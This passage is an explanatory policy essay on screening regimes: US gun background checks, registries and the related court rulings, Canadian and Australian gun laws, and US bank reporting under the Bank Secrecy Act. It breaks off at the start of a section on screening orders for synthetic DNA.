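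The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibited any new federal rule that would set up a registry of guns, owners or sales. It also limited routine inspections of a dealer to one a year. The Brady Act of 1993 added the background check, but it required the FBI to destroy most records of approved sales and forbade the government from using the system to build a registry. Supporters of these limits feared that a list of owners would make confiscation easy. New York City had given them an example in 1991, when it banned certain rifles and used its registration records to write to the owners.

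At first the FBI kept approved buyers' records for six months to audit the system. NRA-ILA (2001), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argued that the law required the FBI to destroy the records immediately, although a federal appeals court had already rejected that reading. The Justice Department later cut the period to 90 days, and in 2004 Congress cut it to 24 hours.

The shorter period made it harder for the FBI to find and correct its mistakes. According to a Federal Register (2004) notice, members of the public asked whether the FBI could still audit its own decisions. Two years earlier, the GAO had studied a more serious problem, which was how to recover guns from people whom the FBI had wrongly approved. Over six months, the FBI had used the stored records to begin recovering 235 of these guns. It would have missed 228 of them if it had destroyed the records by the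 next day.

The ban on using background check records for other purposes held under pressure after the September 11 attacks. FBI agents wanted to check whether people they had detained had recently bought guns, but Attorney General John Ashcroft refused because he read the law as forbidding it. The same government showed no such restraint with phone records under the PATRIOT Act. One likely reason is that the gun laws explicitly named the forbidden use and an organised lobby was watching over them.

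Machine guns are an exception, because the National Firearms Act of 1934 requires owners to register them with the federal government, along with silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. A buyer must send in fingerprints and a photograph and wait for approval, even when buying from a private seller. Since a ban on new machine guns took effect in 1986, civilians have been able to buy only those registered before it. Registered machine guns are rarely used in murders, but registration alone doesn't explain this, because they are also scarce and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

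Congress cut the 200-dollar tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns to zero from the start of 2026 but kept the duty to register them. That August there were 185,744 checks for items covered by the 1934 act, three times as many as a year earlier, according to trade-body figures in The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for August 2026* (2026). The tax had apparently deterred many people who were willing to register.

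### What the Supreme Court allows

The Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this is an individual right, which includes keeping a gun at home for self-defence. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it struck down a New York law that required people to prove a special need before carrying a concealed handgun. The Court also held that if the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction is consistent with the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

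Under this test, judges look for similar laws in earlier centuries and don't consider whether the law works, so they can strike down a law that saves many lives or uphold a useless one. The test differs from both the European proportionality test and the reasonableness test that applies to searches.

The Court has since used the test to rule both for and against gun restrictions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) explains. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), it upheld the ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic violence restraining orders. A court had found that Rahimi threatened another person's safety, and the ban lasted only as long as the order. The justices added that a modern law's historical predecessor must be relevantly similar but need not be identical.

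In *United States v. Hemani* (June 2026), all nine justices ruled for a man who kept a gun at home and used marijuana about every other day. The government had prosecuted him without proof that his drug use had ever made him dangerous. The Court did not rule out prosecuting addicts, people who are intoxicated while they have a gun, or users whom the government can show to be dangerous. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that the Court should go back to weighing the reasons for a gun law against its burden.

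A week later, in *Wolford v. Lopez*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a Hawaii law. The law required people with carry permits to get the owner's express permission before taking a gun into a shop or other private property open to the public (JURIST, *Supreme Court strikes down Hawaii limit on carrying guns onto private property*, 2026).

None of these rulings threatens the background check itself. *Heller* described conditions on commercial gun sales as presumptively lawful, and a footnote in *Bruen* accepted carry permits that require a background check or training, unless long waits or high fees keep ordinary people from getting a permit. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Maryland's permit for handgun buyers, which left a lower court's approval in place but did not settle the question for other states.

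The list of people who fail the check is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it includes whole categories of people whom no court has found dangerous. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the ATF is preparing guidance on sales to marijuana users. A database can show within minutes that a buyer belongs to a category, but not whether he is dangerous. Assessing that would take longer and require more private information, so a ruling that protects gun owners by requiring such an assessment could make the check more intrusive.

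### Missing records and private sales

The FBI can only find what other agencies have sent it or will tell it in time. In April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. The FBI saw a recent drug arrest and answered "delayed". Roof had admitted possessing drugs, and the police report of that admission would have disqualified him, but a faulty list of contacts led the FBI examiner to the wrong police department. After three business days without a final answer, the dealer sold Roof the pistol. In June he murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston. The Justice Department agreed in 2021 to pay 88 million dollars to survivors and the families of victims. Roof would have been refused as an unlawful drug user, the category that *Hemani* narrowed. His arrest didn't involve marijuana, so the ruling might not have helped him, but a single admission of possession would be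 a weaker reason to deny a sale today.

In November 2017 Devin Kelley killed 26 people, counting an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. A military court had convicted him in 2012, when he was an airman, of assaulting his wife and small stepson. The Air Force never sent the FBI his fingerprints or the conviction, so he passed the checks at gun shops years later. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in 1997, and again in 2015, that the armed forces often failed to send in such records, but nobody had made them fix the problem. In 2018 Congress passed a law that requires federal agencies to certify twice a year whether they are submitting their records.

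Many sales would go unchecked even if the database were perfect, because federal law requires no check when one private person sells to another. Surveys suggest that Americans get 28 to 43 percent of their guns from sources other than licensed dealers, according to *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia require checks for most private handgun sales, but a private seller who ignores the rule runs little risk because no record shows that he owned the gun. People who can't pass a check can also send a friend with a clean record to buy a gun, steal one, or make one at home, sometimes from a file for a 3D printer.

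### Do checks or permits save lives?

The number of denials is a poor measure of lives saved, because a denied buyer may get a gun elsewhere and the checks may deter other people from trying to buy one. Researchers therefore compare death rates in states that changed their laws with those in states that didn't.

RAND, a research organisation, has reviewed this work for ten years. Its final edition covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and gives more confidence than before that purchase permits may reduce homicides, as RAND (2026) announced. RAND grades the evidence as limited, moderate or supportive, and Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the grades:

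| Policy | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by licensed dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Checks on private sales | Fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and fewer homicides overall | Limited |
| Laws on storing guns away from children | Fewer gun suicides and accidental shootings among the young | Supportive |

The grades reflect how much good research agrees, not how large an effect is, so a policy graded "limited" may save more lives than one graded "moderate". The strongest evidence is about how guns are stored, which checks at the time of sale can't affect.

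A permit to purchase does more than a background check. Before going to a shop, the buyer usually applies to the police or another public authority, often in person and with fingerprints, and may have to take a safety course. The wait discourages people who want a gun in a moment of anger. A person buying for somebody else has to face an official, not just a shopkeeper who wants to make a sale. In states that also require a permit for private sales, an honest private seller can ask to see the buyer's permit.

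The best-known studies concern Connecticut, which began to require permits for handguns in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed its permit law in 2007. Several use synthetic control, in which researchers weight other states' death rates so that their average matches the rate in the state being studied before its law changed. They then use the weighted average in later years to estimate what would have happened without the change.

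*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that Connecticut's permit law cut gun homicides by an estimated 40 percent, based on data from 1984 to 2005 and a comparison group chosen from 39 states. A simpler comparison with the other states found a smaller reduction. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that Missouri's repeal had raised the gun homicide rate by about 1.1 per 100,000 people a year, or 23 percent. Killings by other means did not rise, so a general crime wave is a less likely explanation. A 2020 study with data up to 2017 put the fall in Connecticut at 28 percent and the rise in Missouri at 47 percent. Webster worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

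These are large effects, but each estimate is based on a single state. The statute that repealed Missouri's permit requirement also widened the right to use force in self-defence, and RAND found good evidence that a related kind of law, which removes the duty to retreat in public, increases homicides. The imitation state can also be a poor match. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* found that young adults' suicides without guns were already higher in Missouri than in its imitation state in 2006, a year before the repeal.

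*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers 48 states and tries to separate the effects of background checks and permits. States that introduced permits had lower rates of gun homicide afterwards, while those that only extended checks to private sales did not. It warns that cause and effect might run the other way, with states adopting permits when gun homicide is already falling. Other research on checks alone is mixed. Four multi-state studies found fewer homicides where checks covered private sales, but an evaluation of California's 1991 law found no change in gun deaths over ten years.

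Permits probably add something that checks lack, though the 40 percent estimate is likely too high. Poor enforcement could explain much of the disappointing record of checks on private sales. A state that adopted permits without requiring the visit to the police or the fingerprints might not get the same benefit, because those may be the parts that make permits work.

### Canada's abandoned registry

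Canada tried to list the guns as well as the owners. It had registered handguns since 1934. In 1989 a man with a legally bought rifle murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal, and in 1995 Parliament passed a law requiring owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns by 2003.

The government had predicted that fees would cover all but 2 million Canadian dollars of the cost. In 2002 the auditor general reported that the whole firearms programme, including licences, would cost more than 1 billion dollars by 2005. Officials had to process millions of forms, many with mistakes, on a computer system whose specifications kept changing. Several provinces refused to help, and the government waived fees to persuade owners to comply.

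Once the registry existed, it was cheap to run. The national police estimated that abolishing long-gun registration would save between 1 and 4 million dollars a year. Police chiefs wanted to keep the registry and said it was searched thousands of times a day. Opponents replied that many of these searches ran automatically whenever an officer looked up an address. A Conservative government, which considered the registry an insult to farmers and hunters, abolished it in April 2012 and had the data destroyed that autumn. Quebec sued to keep its share of the data, lost five to four in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015, and then built its own registry.

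There is little evidence that the law saved lives. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann 2020) compared gun and non-gun deaths from 1981 to 2016, a period that included new gun laws in 1991, 1994 and 2001. It found no associated benefit for homicide or for male suicide overall. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicides fell after the first two laws but hangings rose, and the total hardly changed (rate ratios of 0.994 and 0.993, where 1 means no change). But the study tested packages of laws that combined screening, training and licences, so its results don't isolate the effect of the registry. A registry might also help police solve crimes without having a visible effect on national death rates.

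Canada kept licensing gun owners after it destroyed its registry of rifles and shotguns. To get a first licence, a person must take a safety course, name references and wait at least 28 days. A computer checks licence holders every day against new police reports. Police therefore know who may own a rifle, but outside Quebec they mostly don't know how many rifles each licence holder has.

### Australia before and after Bondi

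Australia registers both owners and guns. After a gunman murdered 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996, the federal government and the states signed the National Firearms Agreement, which calls gun ownership "a privilege, not a right". An applicant must give a genuine reason for wanting a gun, such as farming or sport, and self-defence doesn't count. The states banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the government bought back about 650,000 guns.

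Australia had 13 shootings that killed five or more people in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the two decades after it. Gun suicides and homicides also fell faster than before. But deaths by other means fell too, so researchers disagree about how much of the decline the new laws caused.

The laws did not keep the number of guns down. The country had a record 4.1 million in 2025, more than before the buyback. *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that the average licence holder's collection in Victoria grew from 3.67 guns in 2017 to 4.06 in 2025. Each state still kept its own register. In 2023, after an ambush in Queensland killed two police officers and a neighbour, governments agreed to build a national register, but they had not finished it by July 2026.

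On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police say the gunmen were a father and son inspired by Islamic State. The father, Sajid Akram, legally owned six guns. He received his gun licence in 2023, after Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into his son in 2019 and judged that the son posed no continuing threat.

In a single day in January 2026, the federal parliament passed a law that created a national background check, tightened gun imports and set up another buyback. Of these measures, the check most directly addresses the weakness that the Bondi attack exposed, because it lets states use criminal and security intelligence when they decide on a licence. It also lets a state refuse an applicant because of suspicions that no court has tested and that the applicant may never see. It is uncertain whether the check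 would have stopped Akram, since the agency had cleared his son.

New South Wales, where the attack happened, shortened gun licences from five years to two and limited most owners to four guns, or ten for farmers and sport shooters. Western Australia already had a general limit of five. Victoria rejected its own reviewer's proposal for a limit of four, and Queensland enacted tougher penalties but no limit. The gun industry objects that a limit wouldn't have prevented the attack. This is plausible, because a man with six guns could have kept four. The better argument for a limit is that it would leave fewer guns in private homes for thieves to steal.

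By November 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined the national buyback. Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns* reports that owners in New South Wales could surrender up to 274,000 of the state's roughly one million registered guns. The state's firearms registry can contact the owners directly because it has records of who they are.

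### Gun owners' privacy

American gun owners fear this use of a registry, and Australia and Canada show that the fear is realistic. In May 2020 the Canadian government banned about 1,500 models of gun. It already had the owners of AR-15 rifles on its register of restricted weapons, but it had no list of owners for many of the other models because it had destroyed that list. A registry makes a ban much easier to enforce, though it still takes an elected government to impose one, and both countries offered compensation. People who see gun ownership as a privilege will consider easier enforcement an advantage of a registry, unlike those who see gun ownership as a safeguard against the government.

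Owners also worry that burglars or violent former partners could use a leaked list to find them. In 2012 a newspaper in New York State published a map with the names and addresses of handgun permit holders, which were public records at the time. In June 2022 California's justice department accidentally posted the names, home addresses and other personal data of some 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons, some of whom were probably hiding from someone. Federal law leaves records of gun sales with tens of thousands of dealers, which is safer because no single mistake could expose them all.

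Opponents also object that a registry puts millions of people under permanent watch because a few will commit crimes. Supporters reply that a check at the counter covers only a buyer's record up to that day. If a man buys a rifle and a year later is convicted of beating his wife, the federal government has no list that police could check to learn about the rifle. California does keep records of gun sales, compares them with new convictions and court orders, and sends agents to collect the guns. The work is slow, and more than 20,000 people have been on the state's list at one time. Still, Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that disarming people under domestic violence restraining orders reduces killings of partners, and stronger evidence where the law requires them to hand over their guns.

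Canada's daily check on licence holders is a compromise that alerts police when someone who may own guns has become dangerous, but doesn't record every rifle he has. Officers still have to ask or search to find out which guns he has. This approach would ease much of the fear of confiscation, though a list of licence holders can leak too. In the United States, it would require every gun owner to have a licence, and under *Bruen* the government would have to find a historical precedent for that requirement.

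## Making banks report their customers

An American bank must check a customer when she opens an account and then watch how she uses it for as long as it stays open, whereas a gun dealer checks a buyer only once, at the sale. The bank's duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which limits what banks may keep secret from the government. Congress passed it because tax evaders and drug dealers were hiding money in cash and in foreign accounts.

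Money is a chokepoint for most crime that people commit for profit, since anyone who earns a lot of illegal cash will probably need a bank at some point. The state makes firms do most of the watching. They send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives these totals:

| Report | What triggers it | Does the customer know? | Number in fiscal 2025 |
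|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than 10,000 dollars in cash in a day | She may | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity report | Signs of crime, usually from 5,000 dollars | No, telling her is illegal | 4.8 million |
| Foreign account report | More than 10,000 dollars held abroad | She files it herself | 1.8 million |
| Cash payment to a shop or other business | More than 10,000 dollars | Yes, the business must tell her | 420,400 |
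| Cash carried across the border | More than 10,000 dollars | She usually files it herself | 132,400 |

### One customer and her cash

Suppose Ana runs a cash-only restaurant and wants a business account. Under the know-your-customer (KYC) rules, the bank must establish her name, home address, date of birth and an identifying number. Because the restaurant is a company, the bank also asks who owns and controls it. The law seldom prescribes how to check the answers. Drawing on his experience at the payments firm Stripe, McKenzie explains in *KYC and AML* that each bank writes its own procedure, and regulators judge whether it is adequate and whether the bank follows it. One bank may insist on seeing a driving licence in a branch, while another opens accounts online. Officials have since proposed that firms renting out computing power make similar checks on their customers.

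The bank also asks Ana what her business does and how much cash she expects to deposit. These questions are useful even though a drug dealer would lie, because lying to a bank can be a serious crime and the bank keeps the lie in writing for years. McKenzie argues that this is a large part of KYC's value. Prosecutors who would struggle to prove a complicated fraud can often prove that the suspect deceived his bank, and then press him to plead guilty.

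On Monday Ana deposits 6,000 dollars in the morning and 5,000 in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it must add them together and file a currency transaction report, a form with 57 fields. Nobody suspects Ana of anything, and the teller may tell her about the report.

Ana finds the paperwork embarrassing and starts depositing $9,500 at a time. If she does so to keep the bank from reporting her deposits, she commits the crime of structuring, which carries up to five years in prison even if she earned every dollar honestly and paid her taxes. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

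The bank's software flags the pattern, and an employee reviews the account. If he suspects structuring or another crime, the bank normally has 30 days to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report with a written explanation of what looks wrong. Nobody at the bank may tell Ana about the report, and she can't sue the bank for filing it. This secrecy keeps criminals from moving the money or destroying evidence, but it also keeps an innocent customer from explaining herself. A gun buyer who fails a background check at least learns of it and can appeal.

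Ana's report then goes into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search without a judge's approval. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, including those made through their own computers. Investigators can also send FinCEN the names of people they suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks must check whether they have accounts for them. That year investigators sent 6,883 names, and banks reported 64,259 matches.

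Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa, went through something similar. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost 33,000 dollars from her account without charging her with a crime. She said she had kept her deposits small because her mother had told her it would save the bank paperwork. The government dropped the case in December 2014. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that the money seemed to come from a legal source in about 91 percent of the structuring cases it sampled. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

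### Why the government needs no warrant

Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act almost at once. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld it six to three. The majority held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government would still need legal process to see them. It also held that the reporting rule did not violate the banks' own rights. It declined to decide whether the rule violated the depositors' rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions over $10,000.

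*United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned the government's access to bank records. Federal agents investigating Mitch Miller for running an illegal whiskey still in Georgia served subpoenas on his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. Miller objected that the subpoenas were defective, but the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that he had no constitutional right at stake. The Court held that the papers were the banks' business records, and that a depositor takes the risk that anyone he tells about his affairs will tell the government.

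This is the third-party doctrine. Its weakness is that it treats having a bank account as a free choice to share information. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that nobody can take part in modern economic life without an account. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that the Court had rejected depositors' challenge in 1974 as too early and was now rejecting Miller's as too late. Together, the two rulings let the government require a bank to create a record and then obtain it without giving the customer any say.

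Congress gave a partial answer in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal investigators who want a person's bank records must usually notify her and give her a chance to object in court. But the act doesn't bind state or local police, and it exempts grand jury subpoenas. It also exempts the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires, so it doesn't protect Ana when her bank files one about her.

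In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five to four that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past locations from the phone company. The majority reasoned that this data reveals a person's life in great detail and that phones produce it automatically, but said it was not overturning *Miller*. *Chatrie*, the 2026 case about Google's records, also concerned location data. Treating financial records differently from location data is hard to defend on grounds of privacy, because a year of card payments can reveal someone's doctor, church and political donations. *Miller* still governs financial records, however. In 2025 the Court declined to hear a case brought by Jim Harper, a Coinbase customer, after the IRS obtained records of more than 14,000 of the cryptocurrency exchange's users.

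### A threshold that inflation lowered

The six-justice majority in *Shultz* depended on the votes of Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun. Both accepted the reporting rule with its threshold of 10,000 dollars, but they warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a great deal about a person's activities and beliefs.

The threshold has stayed at 10,000 dollars since the Treasury set it in 1972, two years after the act. The consumer price index averaged 38.8 in 1970, 41.8 in 1972 and about 322 in 2025, so the equivalent amounts today are:

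- from 1970: 10,000 × 322 ÷ 38.8 ≈ 83,000 dollars
- from 1972: 10,000 × 322 ÷ 41.8 ≈ 77,000 dollars

The government now collects reports on sums worth as little as about 1,300 dollars in 1972 money. Inflation has produced what is arguably the extension that Powell warned about, without any official having to propose it. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of these reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

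Investigators resist a higher threshold for cash reports. In 46 percent of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report below 20,000 dollars, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). The investigators may not have needed that report, since they might have had larger ones on the same person or learned the same thing elsewhere. When GAO surveyed police and other law enforcement agencies, an estimated 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64 percent said they would have worked about as efficiently.

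### How many reports investigators use

The FBI has published the best recent count. In fiscal 2025, people under investigation in five of its programmes appeared in 20,132 suspicious activity reports and 18,318 cash reports. Dividing by the annual totals gives:

- suspicious activity reports: 20,132 ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 0.42 percent
- cash reports: 18,318 ÷ 21.5 million ≈ 0.09 percent
- both together: 38,450 ÷ 26.3 million ≈ 0.15 percent, or about one in 700

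The true share is surely higher, because the count leaves out the IRS, the Drug Enforcement Administration and local police. But a report may name a suspect without helping to catch him.

Records of who opened the reports give a larger number. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's website to open about 5.4 percent of the cash reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023. This count is rough as well, because it includes reports that agencies downloaded in batches but never read, and misses information that investigators read on the search results page. Agencies could find out how many reports are useful by recording which ones helped them, but ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), citing an earlier GAO review, reported that they mostly don't. Banks therefore rarely learn whether their reports were useful.

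A report that nobody has opened may still have some value, because nobody knows in advance which restaurant owner will come under investigation in five years. A searchable archive will therefore always contain mostly unused records. But the same argument could be made for any mass collection of data, including the phone records that the NSA gathered, so the possibility that a record will be useful one day is not enough to make collecting it proportionate.

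### Defensive filing

A bank risks an enormous fine if it fails to report a money launderer, while reporting an innocent customer takes only staff time. Banks therefore report when in doubt, a habit known as defensive filing.

Suppose filing a report costs a bank 500 dollars in staff time, and failing to report a real launderer would cost it 10 million dollars in penalties. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance of that penalty exceeds 500 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in 20,000. At that threshold, a bank would report 19,999 harmless customers for every launderer. Doubling the fine would make it report even weaker suspicions. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts formalized this argument and showed that higher fines can leave investigators with less information, because the important reports get lost among the others. He suggested charging banks a fee for each report.

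Banks seem to behave this way. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that if suspicious activity reports had kept growing as they did before the PATRIOT Act of 2001, banks would have filed about 600,000 in 2014. They filed 927,000, or 55 percent more, although the act did not directly widen what they had to report. Better software or more crime could explain some of the increase. Cash reports are a clearer example. Banks may exempt certain low-risk business customers from these reports, but large banks told GAO that they seldom do, because an exemption takes more work and carries more legal risk than filing another report.

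The banks' own figures show that little of this work leads to follow-up from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, the industry's lobby group, surveyed banks about their work in 2017 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks reviewed roughly 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to the American Action Forum, and they employed over 14,000 people to comply with the rules. The Bank Policy Institute says that about 4 percent of those reports led to any follow-up, which is about 25,600 reports, or one for every 625 alerts. The lobby group has an interest in a low number, and a bank doesn't necessarily find out when an investigator reads its report.

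The fines do punish real failures. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty after three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with the help of employees who took gift cards as bribes. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in all, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. But a bank's compliance officer can protect himself from such a case by filing many useless reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to weaken this incentive. They told banks that they didn't have to report a customer just because her deposits came close to $10,000, or write down why they had decided against a report.

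### Does it stop criminals?

The worldwide system intercepts very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated the system's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent and calculated that banks and other firms spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recover. These percentages are very uncertain because nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money, but estimates of that total would have to be at least ten times too high for the results to look good.

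In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Nicholas Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measures the American regime by the cases it starts. He estimates that the IRS's criminal division opened 2,631 investigations in 2025 and that about 275 began with a suspicious activity report. He compares this with compliance costs of 59 billion dollars a year, an estimate from LexisNexis, which sells compliance software. The IRS says that 11.7 percent of its investigations began with a filing of any kind, which would be 308 on Anthony's total. Cash reports started 9.2 percent of those 308, or about 28 cases, although banks and other firms file more than 20 million cash reports a year.

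The comparison is unfair to the regime in one respect, because it leaves out every agency except the IRS. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports. Many reports also help with investigations that began in another way. The IRS had at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases it opened. Anthony replies that investigators who already have a suspect can ask a judge for a warrant. But they first have to know which bank to search, and about three quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey said that getting information about accounts was a very important use of cash reports. Investigators can also find the right bank through the system for sending suspects' names to banks, which doesn't require reports on people who aren't suspects. Two thirds of the agencies said they could have used that system instead of cash reports, but only a quarter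 said it would have been similarly efficient.

Defenders also say that the regime deters crime, which wouldn't show up in seizures or arrests. Most of the officials GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many added that this exposes criminals in other ways, for example when they structure deposits. Financial firms report more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year. Some of the people reported, like Hinders, are presumably avoiding paperwork rather than hiding a crime.

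The price of laundering would be a better test of deterrence, since effective controls should make it expensive. American drug investigators have said that Chinese networks charge cartels as little as one or two percent, far less than older brokers did. If that is right, the controls do not greatly hinder large, organised criminals. They probably hinder amateurs and give prosecutors useful evidence against people they already suspect. Those benefits are real, but they fall well short of keeping criminal money out of banks and do little to justify 21.5 million cash reports a year.

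### What customers lose

The most serious harm to an innocent customer is often the loss of her account. A bank that has reported someone several times may decide she is no longer worth the risk, and it can't tell her about the reports. Other banks may then turn her down too.

Some groups lose access to banking because of the work they do, even if they have done nothing wrong. GAO asked banks why they had closed the accounts of money transmitters, the firms through which many migrants send money home. Banks mentioned the cost of compliance and missing information, but also the attention these customers drew from regulators. GAO uses the term "derisking" for dropping customers to avoid trouble with supervisors. Charities that work in war zones have the same problem. McKenzie adds that many banks expect little profit from a customer without a driving licence, who may be poor or an undocumented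 immigrant. When bank staff refuse such a customer, they blame the government, although the refusal is partly a business decision.

Customers also lose control over who sees their records. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that by 2019 FinCEN had given 11 agencies access to complete copies of the database, which about 35,000 of their users could search. FinCEN could not produce any record of why it began doing this or how it judged each agency's request, and it had never reviewed whether the agencies still needed the copies. It accepted the inspector general's recommendations and now plans to reassess each agency every five years.

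The records can leak as well. A Treasury employee, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, gave more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports to a BuzzFeed journalist, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison. The leak exposed private information about people who had not been convicted of a crime. It also revealed to the public that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported. Filing a report doesn't oblige a bank to stop the transaction.

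### Where the line runs now

In March 2025, to find drug cartels' money, FinCEN ordered cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 postal districts near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than 200 dollars. That is about 26 dollars in 1972 prices, so the order would have covered a worker cashing an ordinary pay cheque. Small businesses sued in California and Texas, arguing that the paperwork would ruin them and drive away their customers. Federal judges in both states blocked the order for the businesses in those cases, mainly because FinCEN had probably broken the rules for making such orders, and did not have to settle the constitutional question that Powell had raised. In September FinCEN renewed the order with a threshold of 1,000 dollars and extended it to more counties.

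Criminals can hide behind a company because most American states don't ask who really owns it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to give FinCEN their owners' names, birth dates and addresses, which law enforcement could then request. Business groups sued, and in March 2025, the same month as the 200-dollar order, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. GAO reports that the exemption covered about 99 percent of the companies previously subject to the rule. An appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, but the exemption remained.

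The two decisions are hard to reconcile as a policy on money laundering. Company owners had lobbyists, and even a cartel that moves millions can form an American company without telling FinCEN who owns it. A cleaner in El Paso, however, could have had to show identification to send her mother 300 dollars.

Europe's dispute was about who should see the owners' names. A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their ownership registers to the general public, and a Luxembourg company and a businessman challenged it. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim and that public registers could help, but it found that the directive went further than strictly necessary, because anyone could look up an owner out of curiosity and keep the data. An earlier rule had limited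 access to people with a legitimate interest, and the court held that the difficulty of defining that interest did not justify giving everyone access. The authorities and banks kept their access. In 2024 the EU adopted rules that treat journalists and anti-corruption groups as having a legitimate interest. An American court applying *Miller* would have had no comparable way to keep the register but limit who could see it.

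Under a rule that FinCEN proposed on 7 April 2026, regulators would look more at whether a bank's controls work and less at whether it has followed every procedure. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects regulators to concentrate on significant or systemic failures. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the basic structure of banks' compliance programmes would stay the same. The proposal could reduce defensive filing if banks came to believe that regulators would forgive honest mistakes.

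In *What 111 industry voices told FinCEN about the future of AML*, written for a seller of compliance software, Perelman (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the public comments supported the general direction. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, objected that a criminal under sanctions needs only one gap at one bank, so a standard that looks for systemic failure could miss the gap that matters. Banks pointed out a more practical problem, which is that the government wants to judge them by the usefulness of their reports but still hasn't told them which reports were useful, even though a 2020 law requires it to.

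## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers much as banks do, but they can also examine the product before shipping it. DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. A biologist who needs a gene pastes its letters into a company's website and receives the DNA by post some days later. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and crops.

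Scientists can also rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequence alone. In 2002 a team in New York State made infectious poliovirus from published data and DNA bought from commercial suppliers. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American debate about screening largely to that experiment.

The sequences of many dangerous viruses are on the internet, and no government can recall them, but a digital sequence cannot infect anyone. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. Screening synthesis orders is a less complete control than restricting plutonium, because a person could still steal a pathogen, find it in nature or alter DNA that already exists. Rebuilding a virus also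 takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

### From order to shipment

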